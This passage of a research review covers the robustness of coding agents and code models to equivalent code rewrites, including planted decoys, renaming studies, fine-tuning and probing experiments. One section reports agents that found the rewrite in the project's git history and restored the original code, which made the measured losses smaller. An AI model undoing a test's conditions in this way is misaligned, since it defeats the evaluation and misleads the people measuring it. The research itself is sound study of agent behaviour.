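For the rewritten side, the researchers had to divide R runs among N versions with K runs each. The variance formula given earlier, which favours one run per version, follows in two steps. If the agent solves a particular version with probability p, a single run on it has variance p(1 − p). With ν as the average of that quantity and σ² as the variance of p between versions, the success rate observed on one version has variance

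σ² + ν/K

because repeated runs average out the agent's luck but not the choice of version. Averaging over N independent versions divides this by N. Since N = R/K, the result is

(σ² + ν/K) / N = (Kσ² + ν) / R

For example, suppose the agent has a 90% chance of solving half the versions and a 50% chance of solving the other half. Its average success rate is 70%. The variance between versions is 0.2² = 0.04, and the average noise is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17. With 20 runs, the options include:

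| Versions | Runs on each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.0105 | 10 points |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0185 | 14 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0485 | 22 points |

Twenty runs on a single version would give a good estimate for that version, but the version might be easier or harder than most.

With only one run per version, a failure could be due to the version or to chance, so the method cannot identify which versions cause trouble. Researchers could still roughly compare the types of rewrite by pooling results, since each type should appear in about 230 of the 1,080 versions that every pair of model and scaffold received. The paper does not report such a comparison.

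### Losses in success rate

The average loss was positive in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in 6 of them the 95% interval excluded zero. If rewriting had no effect, about half the losses would be positive and perhaps one interval would exclude zero, so the agents probably did slightly worse on rewritten code. The table averages over the four models.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Success on originals | Loss |
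|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.05% | 1.34 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro. The other three models lost about 0.3 points on average in the same setting.

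Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point average loss. Two came from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The third came from the chat program element-web and had the largest loss of any task, 50 points. The rewriting software changes only Python files, and *MemTrace* (2026) lists element-web as a TypeScript project, so the software probably didn't change the code that needed fixing. The loss may be due to chance or to an indirect effect, such as odd code elsewhere distracting the agent. Without this task, the average loss would be about 5 points.

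Results for single tasks are generally too noisy to interpret. With 20 runs on each version of the code, only differences of roughly 25 points or more can be distinguished from zero. Of the 432 combinations of task and configuration, 14 (3%) showed a difference that large, which is no more than chance might produce. Some of the large differences were improvements. For example, MiniMax with OpenCode scored 55 points higher on the rewritten version of a task from the plotting library seaborn.

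The intervals for the averages also cover only variation between runs on these tasks, so Opus 4.5's loss could be quite different on another 26 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

### Rankings that change with the scaffold

*A Jagged Frontier* found that no model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 and 0.5, respectively. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.5 lost the most of any model with mini-SWE-agent but the least with OpenCode.

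Some of this reshuffling is expected even if the models are equally robust. For an agent that solves about 85% of 28 tasks, chance alone can give the average loss a standard error of up to about 2 points. Most gaps between models are around that size, so their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Qwen's 5.3-point difference between scaffolds is harder to attribute to chance, though the paper does not test it directly.

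Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that the simpler scaffold is more robust, because mini-SWE-agent had the smaller average loss on both benchmarks, though the difference on SWE-bench Verified was only half a point. The ranking of models by overall success was much steadier. It stayed the same after rewriting in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark, and in the fourth, two models originally 0.2 points apart changed places.

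### Higher costs on solved tasks

Rewriting affected cost more consistently than success. In solved runs on SWE-bench Verified, the average price of the text the models read and wrote rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent.

The higher cost may be due to longer files rather than code that is harder for the agents to follow. Several rewrites make files longer, and every token a model reads adds to the cost. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9%, while the cost per step rose in 12 of the 16 configurations, as would be expected with longer files. Adding the same amount of ordinary-looking code to the originals would help separate the two explanations.

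On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent took fewer steps on the rewritten version of every task, about 20% fewer on average, but wrote more than twice as much per step. The paper reports using the same settings for original and rewritten code, and does not explain why such a uniform change appeared on this benchmark and almost disappeared on the other.

### False search results

If the agents had depended heavily on the usual form of code, they should have lost more than a few points, so the small losses are evidence against such dependence, at least on tasks like these. They are much weaker evidence about what caused the failures.

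Two of the fourteen rewrites plant decoys. A model extracts phrases and method names from the problem report, and the software inserts them into code that has no effect. If users report the message "limit exceeded", a version might contain this function:

```python
def load_settings(path):
    marker = "limit exceeded"
    return read_file(path)
```

An agent that searches the project for the message will find this irrelevant function. If another rewrite has split the real message, the search will also miss the line that produces it.

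A human programmer would also lose time to these changes, so a failure caused by a decoy is weak evidence about whether the model relies on common coding patterns when it reads a function. But the software draws three of fourteen rewrites at random, so about 40% of the versions should include at least one decoy rewrite, and 55% should include a decoy or split strings. Only 21% should include swapped comparisons, which add no work and don't change names.

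Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs, chosen mainly for unusual results or signs that the rewriting had interfered. In one, decoys cluttered the search results and misled Opus 4.5. In another, a test failed in code that contained a split string. Kimi attributed the failure to the string rather than to its own patch, and submitted a wrong fix.

The researchers did not measure surprisal, so it is also unknown whether the versions that caused failures were the less probable ones. Testing this would require leaving out the decoys and comparing probable and improbable rewrites of similar length in the files that agents read.

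### Agents that undo the rewriting

Some agents noticed that something was wrong with the code. While working on the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version. During development, Mahmud and colleagues saw agents do this so often that they limited the number of decoys.

When the agent restores the original code, the run becomes another test on the original, and including it makes the measured loss too small. The paper doesn't report how often this happened in the final experiment. Hiding the rewrite from the project's history would prevent it. This would also be more realistic, since a project that was always written in an unusual style has no ordinary version to restore.

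Opus 4.5 worked out that some complicated conditions in qutebrowser were always true and simplified them in its patch. Unlike restoring an old version, this required attention to what the conditions did, but it also meant more edits and more chances to break something. In another qutebrowser run, MiniMax avoided the rewritten files and looked for information elsewhere. On the Requests library, Opus 4.5 read rewritten code several times without mentioning it.

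### Renaming a whole repository

In a later study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same kind of tasks more thoroughly and found larger losses. They made four kinds of change to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified: they reworded the problem report, renamed the project's files and identifiers, reordered functions within files, and had an AI agent rewrite the code near the fix in a different form. For the last two, they kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over three versions of each task.

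| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on originals | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded report | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| New order of functions | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code near the fix | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four changes | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Of these, rewriting the code near the fix is the closest to an improbable rewrite, and its effect is about as small as the average losses in *A Jagged Frontier*. But the rewritten code may not have been improbable, because an AI system wrote it and another model could assign fairly high probability to code in that style.

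Renaming had the largest effect. In the web framework Django, for example, `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, although it produced the same patch both times. In the two models analysed, over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project rather than editing or testing.

Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to memorisation. Django's names appear throughout the public code that models learn from, as do the benchmark's own solutions. To test this explanation, they gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes, so the changes themselves did not seem to make repairs harder.

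This supports their explanation, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the model had lost the same fraction of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that could be lost in chance variation. Knowing Django's vocabulary is also useful without any memory of the benchmark, since even a programmer who had worked with Django for years would be slower in a copy with every name changed.

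Moving information around had an even larger effect. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent imports through chains of four extra files, moved constants into separate data files, and placed near-copies beside the file that needed fixing. The average success of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The programs behaved the same, but the agents had to do much more work to follow them, so the drop is better evidence of difficulty finding and combining information than of difficulty with unfamiliar style.

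### Whether running code makes up for weak reading

An agent that misreads an unusual function can run it and see what it returns. Drăgoi (2026) suggests in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* that this feedback explains why agents seem more robust than models that answer a single prompt. He ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ten times each on original and rewritten versions of 25 Java tasks. The rewrites renamed about 900 identifiers per task, changed loops and conditions, and reordered methods.

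None of the average changes in score was statistically significant. Claude Code's average rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points after rewriting, and Codex's stayed within 1.3 points of its original. Both agents tended to search and read more when all the rewrites were applied, but the evidence for this was weak.

These results are less reassuring than they look. Drăgoi measured the share of tests that passed, while SWE-bench normally requires all of them to pass. If a project has 200 relevant tests and the bug affects two of them, an agent that changes nothing scores 99%, so a rewrite could prevent many correct repairs while barely changing the average score. The new names were also similar in meaning to the old ones, so the agents still had most of the information that names provide.

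The thesis does not compare the same models with and without the ability to run code, so it cannot show that feedback was the reason. In a related experiment on ordinary code, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told two models to write new tests while repairing SWE-bench Verified tasks, and told two others not to (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*). The instructions changed the number of solved tasks by between 0 and 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was significant. But the agents could still run existing tests and short commands, so the experiment did not remove feedback altogether.

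Chen, Yang and colleagues found weak evidence that running code helps. When they made all four changes, 31% of DeepSeek's extra actions were quick runs of code to see what it did, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek lost 8% of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 24%. But DeepSeek was already the stronger agent on the original code and took about four times as many actions there, so its smaller loss may have other causes. A direct test would give the same agent original and rewritten code, with and without permission to run code. If feedback from running code compensates for weak reading, rewriting should lower the agent's success rate more when it cannot run code.

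No study seems to have tried equivalent rewrites on the strongest agents of late 2026. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in changing workspaces and finds that agents often fail after a mid-task change. But those changes are relevant to the task, and the agents are supposed to respond to them.

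## Retraining and probing models to find the cause

To find out why an answer changed, researchers can alter a model's training and repeat the test, or search inside the model for the information it needed.

### What retraining can show

If a model fails on unusual code because its training data contained little of it, training the model on unusual code should reduce the failures. If the failures fall, training mostly on human-style code was probably part of the cause. But almost any further training can improve a model, so researchers also need a comparison model that gets the same amount of further training on ordinary code. They also need to test rewrites absent from the training, because a model may learn to handle particular rewrites without learning about equivalence in general.

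Comparing retraining on altered code with ordinary training can change the conclusion about the cause. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026), the original models lost an average of 78.2% of their score on altered inputs. The loss fell to 12.8% after fine-tuning, or further training for a task, on unaltered data, and to 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered data. Fine-tuning on unaltered data therefore produced about 93% of the improvement, which suggests that much of the original weakness came from inexperience with the task.

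*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* found less benefit from ordinary data. Training models on unaltered pairs alone to judge whether two programs are equivalent only modestly improved their accuracy on altered pairs. The benefit of ordinary training evidently depends on the task and the model, so each study needs its own comparison.

### Turning odd code back into human code

Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *NatGen*, trained a model to undo improbable rewrites. They took functions in eight programming languages, applied one randomly chosen rewrite to each, and had the model write out the original function. The rewrites were:

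- converting between `for` and `while` loops
- inserting code that never runs
- swapping blocks
- swapping operands
- introducing constructions that confuse people, such as `i = j++`
- renaming some of the variables to labels such as `VAR_1`

The training minimises the surprisal of the original code, given the rewritten version:

loss = −Σ log p(original token | rewritten function, earlier original tokens)

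To do well, the model must learn which form programmers would have chosen and infer from the rewritten function what the original contained.

NatGen exactly restored the original for 70.39% of functions held out from training. It removed dead code 99% of the time, though Chakraborty and colleagues think this was easy because the code they inserted was simple and formulaic. It undid more than 80% of block swaps, but restored only about 40% of functions with renamed variables. Exact recovery is a harsh test for names, since several may suit the same variable.

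The rewrite that turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop is not always equivalent. It copies the loop's update step in front of every `break`, but a `for` loop skips that step when it breaks. If a program searches a list, breaks at the matching item and returns the loop variable, the rewritten version returns a position one too high. In such cases, the training teaches the model to treat programs that behave differently as the same.

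NatGen started from CodeT5, and its gains over CodeT5 on later tasks were small. Its exact-match score was 66.2% for translating Java to C#, compared with 65.9% for CodeT5, and 67.3% compared with 66.0% in the other direction. It also fixed 22.26% of one set of short bugs, compared with 21.79%. Even these gains may not come from the rewrites, because NatGen had 25,000 more training steps than CodeT5 and was not compared with a model given the same number of extra steps of ordinary training.

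The later tasks used ordinary code, so they do not show whether NatGen became less sensitive to unusual code. The training may even have made it more likely to write the usual form, because the human-written version was always the correct answer.

### Practice at writing equivalent programs

A newer method, SemRep, trains a model to produce equivalent programs in any form. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. The model received a program and had to write a different one with the same behaviour. Its reward was:

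1.3 × (1 if the program compiles) + 0.5 × (1 if it gives the same outputs on the tests)

The researchers rejected exact copies, since a model could otherwise earn the full reward by returning its input. They then trained the model to edit code according to instructions. The finished system first writes an equivalent version of the program and then makes the requested change.

SemRep and the comparison model both started from the open model QwQ-32B and had the same training budget. The comparison model was trained only on editing, while SemRep's training was split equally between equivalent programs and editing. The robustness test used altered problems from EditBench, a collection of real editing requests. The table gives the share of problems solved and the share with unchanged test results, which is the researchers' measure of consistency.

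| Model | Solved, original | Solved, altered | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.93% | 47.22% | 76.85% |
| QwQ-32B trained only on editing | 53.70% | 50.93% | 75.00% |
| SemRep | 57.41% | 53.70% | 88.89% |

SemRep was the most consistent, and ordinary training on editing did not improve consistency. But SemRep's success rate fell by 3.7 points, the same as the untrained model's and slightly more than the comparison model's. The percentages fit a total of 108 problems, so each drop is three or four problems.

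The consistency measure appears to require the same result on every test, so a problem can count as changed even if the model fails it both times. The rate of invariance failure could therefore be from about 6% to 13% for SemRep and from 5% to 26% for the comparison model. The models sampled their answers at random, and the paper does not report how consistent they were on repeated runs of the unaltered problems.

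The higher consistency may come from the training or from the extra step of rewriting the program before editing it, which could turn an odd program back into a more familiar one. On the unaltered problems, adding the step to the comparison model raised its score to 56.48%, while the specially trained model scored 55.56% without the step. Testing both versions for robustness would help separate the two explanations.

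The alterations also included changes to documentation and layout, and the code changes came from NatGen's rewrites. SemRep generated its own rewrites during training, and Li and colleagues did not check which of the test rewrites were among them. The result therefore does not show that SemRep is robust to unfamiliar kinds of rewrite.

### Rewrites absent from training

For each of their eleven rewrites, Risse and Böhme trained six detectors of security flaws on code altered by that rewrite, then tested them on code altered by the same rewrite and by each of the others. On their two datasets, rewriting only the test code lowered scores by an average of 2.5 and 4.3 points. Training on the same rewrite recovered 69% and 66% of these losses. Training on a different rewrite made the losses about 30% and 78% larger.

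Their design partly explains this result. They applied the rewrite to every function in the training set, which replaced one narrow style with another instead of adding variety. For example, there is no reason to expect a detector trained only on functions with an added comment to handle reordered parameters better than one trained on the originals. Training on a mix of many rewrites and ordinary code would be a fairer test of whether varied training teaches equivalence.

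He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, came closer to this. They further trained four small models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on original functions and on versions with one of six rewrites. The models learned to fill in hidden tokens and to give similar vectors to versions of the same function and dissimilar vectors to different functions. The test programs had all the applicable rewrites at once, a combination that never occurred in training.

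The extra training helped every model on every dataset. For clone detection (finding programs that do the same thing), it recovered a median of 29.6% of the accuracy lost to rewriting. For classifying programs by the problem they solve, the median was 8.7%. Most of the loss remained, even though the extra training had covered each rewrite separately.

Further tests on CodeBERT help show which part of the training mattered. On rewritten Java programs, its clone-detection score was 51.2 before the extra training, 56.1 after training only to fill in tokens, and 59.3 after the full method. Exposure to the altered code may therefore account for more than half of the gain, and training on which programs were equivalent for the rest. But the tests did not include a comparison with the same amount of training on unaltered code. CodeBERT's score on the original programs also rose, from 77.3 to 82.4,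 so some of the gain may reflect a generally better model.

The benefits also carried over to C++, although the extra training used only Java and Python. CodeBERT's score on rewritten C++ programs rose from 25.6 to 31.4. The C++ test used the same six rewrites, though, and He and colleagues claim robustness only to that family of rewrites.

### Inventing new rewrites automatically

*Auto-SPT* tests models on a much wider range of rewrites. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose new kinds of rewrite and write code to apply them. For each proposal, the researchers generate 20 implementations and keep the one that best preserves test results while making the detector treat the original and rewritten programs as different. A search then combines rewrites over up to ten rounds to find the most damaging sequence for each program.

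The table shows the average distance that four clone detectors assigned between the original code and its most damaging equivalent version. A distance of 0 means the detector treats the two as equivalent, and 1 means it treats them as unrelated. The four familiar types of rewrite are renaming, changing conditions, converting loops and swapping branches.

| Detector | Four familiar types, ReCode's software | Four familiar types, new software | 20 implementations of those four types | 20 new types |
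|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

The new types hurt performance far more than the same number of implementations of familiar types, so having more rewrites to choose from does not explain the difference. But many of the new types, such as "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration", seem to add extra logic to the program, so they may make it harder to follow as well as less probable. As in ReCode, the scores describe worst cases, not typical rewrites.

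The researchers then retrained CodeBERT, applying one of the four familiar types of rewrite to about half of the training programs. Training with ReCode's software helped most against rewrites from that software and only a little against new implementations of the same four types, so a familiar type of rewrite can still be partly new to a model if different software produces it. Training with the new implementations helped against both sets of implementations, but only slightly against the 20 new types.

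Shen and colleagues found that retraining models on anonymous names only partly closed the gap on confusing ones, which is consistent with limited transfer. These experiments support the idea that narrow training data is one cause of models' sensitivity to form. They also suggest that adding a few rewrites to the training data mostly teaches models those rewrites.

### What a probe measures

Probing leaves the model as it is and examines its *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer of the network. A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the program from these numbers. A linear probe calculates a score:

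score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. If the probe also predicts the property well on new programs, the activations contain information about it in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), Vasson, Ognev and colleagues applied this method to the role a variable plays, using eleven roles that the computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi defined for teaching and studying programming. In the earlier function `capped_sum`, for example, `total` is a *gatherer* because it accumulates values, `i` is a *stepper* because it moves through a predictable sequence, and `limit` is a *fixed value*.

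The researchers used software to label the roles of variables in 126,926 files and tested five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They paired each variable that had a role with a similar one that lacked it. Given one variable with the role and one without, the probes ranked the one with the role higher about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a sample that a person checked, about 86% of the roles assigned by the software were right, but the software missed about a third of the roles the person found.

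The position of the probe matters because these models read from left to right. When a model reaches the first `total` in `total = total + values[i]`, it has not yet read the rest of the line. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted another mention of the variable after the line, such as `print(total)`, and took the activations at that mention.

### Role recovery after names and roles change

Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' ranking accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. The accuracy of a classifier that used only the names fell from 60% to 49%, about chance. The probes therefore did not depend mainly on the variable's own name. But the researchers left other names and comments unchanged, so the test was much milder than renaming everything in a program.

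They also made edits that kept a variable's name but changed its role. For instance, changing `total = total + values[i]` to `total = values[i]` makes `total` hold the latest value instead of a sum. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version for the old role in 81% to 88% of pairs. A classifier that used only the text of the code did so in 75%, so the activations added some information beyond the surface patterns in the text.

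However, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. Their scores usually fell after the edit, but often not below the preset cut-off. The probes may have been responding partly to surrounding code that still looked typical of the old role.

### Changing the activations

A probe can show that information is present, but an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it. Vasson and colleagues first used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, to find a direction associated with each role. While the model wrote solutions to short Python problems, they added this direction to its activations:

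h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength. In other runs, they altered the model's weights to remove the direction. If the model used this information to determine how a variable behaves, adding or removing the direction should change that variable's role in the program without breaking the solution.

Adding a direction had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, it produced the intended role in only 10% to 19% of the cases where the reference solution had that role and the model's usual solution did not.

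Removing a direction changed more programs but usually broke them. In the three Gemma models, the role disappeared in 41 of 91, 72 of 109 and 131 of 187 cases, but only 2, 4 and 15 of the resulting programs passed the tests. Removal succeeded at most 3.7 percentage points more often than with random directions, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The researchers also tried intervening with directions taken from the probes, using only strengths that lowered accuracy by at most five points. In ten of the eleven combinations of model and role, not intervening worked best. In the other, the probe's direction produced the intended role in a working program in one of five cases, the same rate as a random direction.

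The interventions changed the models' behaviour but gave no clear evidence of control over variable roles specifically. This does not prove that the models ignore roles. The directions from single features predicted roles much less accurately than the full probes, so they may have been a poor way to manipulate the role information. A correct solution may also not need the role, because a programmer can add up a list with Python's `sum` instead of a gatherer.

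### Why a model may not use what a probe finds

Suppose a model's activations are two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The number h₂ tracks a variable's role perfectly, but the later layers calculate the answer from h₁ alone. A probe that reads h₂ will always identify the role, even though changing h₂ would never change the answer. A successful probe therefore shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the rest of the model may not use it. The same caution applies to the distances between program vectors that Ahmed and colleagues measured.

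The information may also come too late. When Vasson and colleagues took activations from the variable's original position instead of the inserted mention, the probes distinguished original roles from edited ones only 50% to 59% of the time. A model choosing a token at that point cannot use evidence from later in the text.

Other parts of the model may also override useful information. Vasson and colleagues cite Rai and colleagues (2025), who traced errors in balancing parentheses to faulty components that overpowered sound ones, and Lucchetti and Guha (2025), who corrected some wrong predictions of variable types by shifting the model's activations. In those cases the model could produce the right answer but didn't normally do so.

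A model might fail on some improbable rewrites because it represents the behaviour of a swapped comparison correctly but still chooses the more common operator. Researchers could probe for the relevant fact in pairs where the model answers correctly on the original code but incorrectly on the rewrite. If the probe fails only on the rewrite, the model probably did not extract the fact from the unusual form. If the probe succeeds on both versions, replacing the rewrite's activations at the probed point with those from the original would help show whether a later step caused the error.
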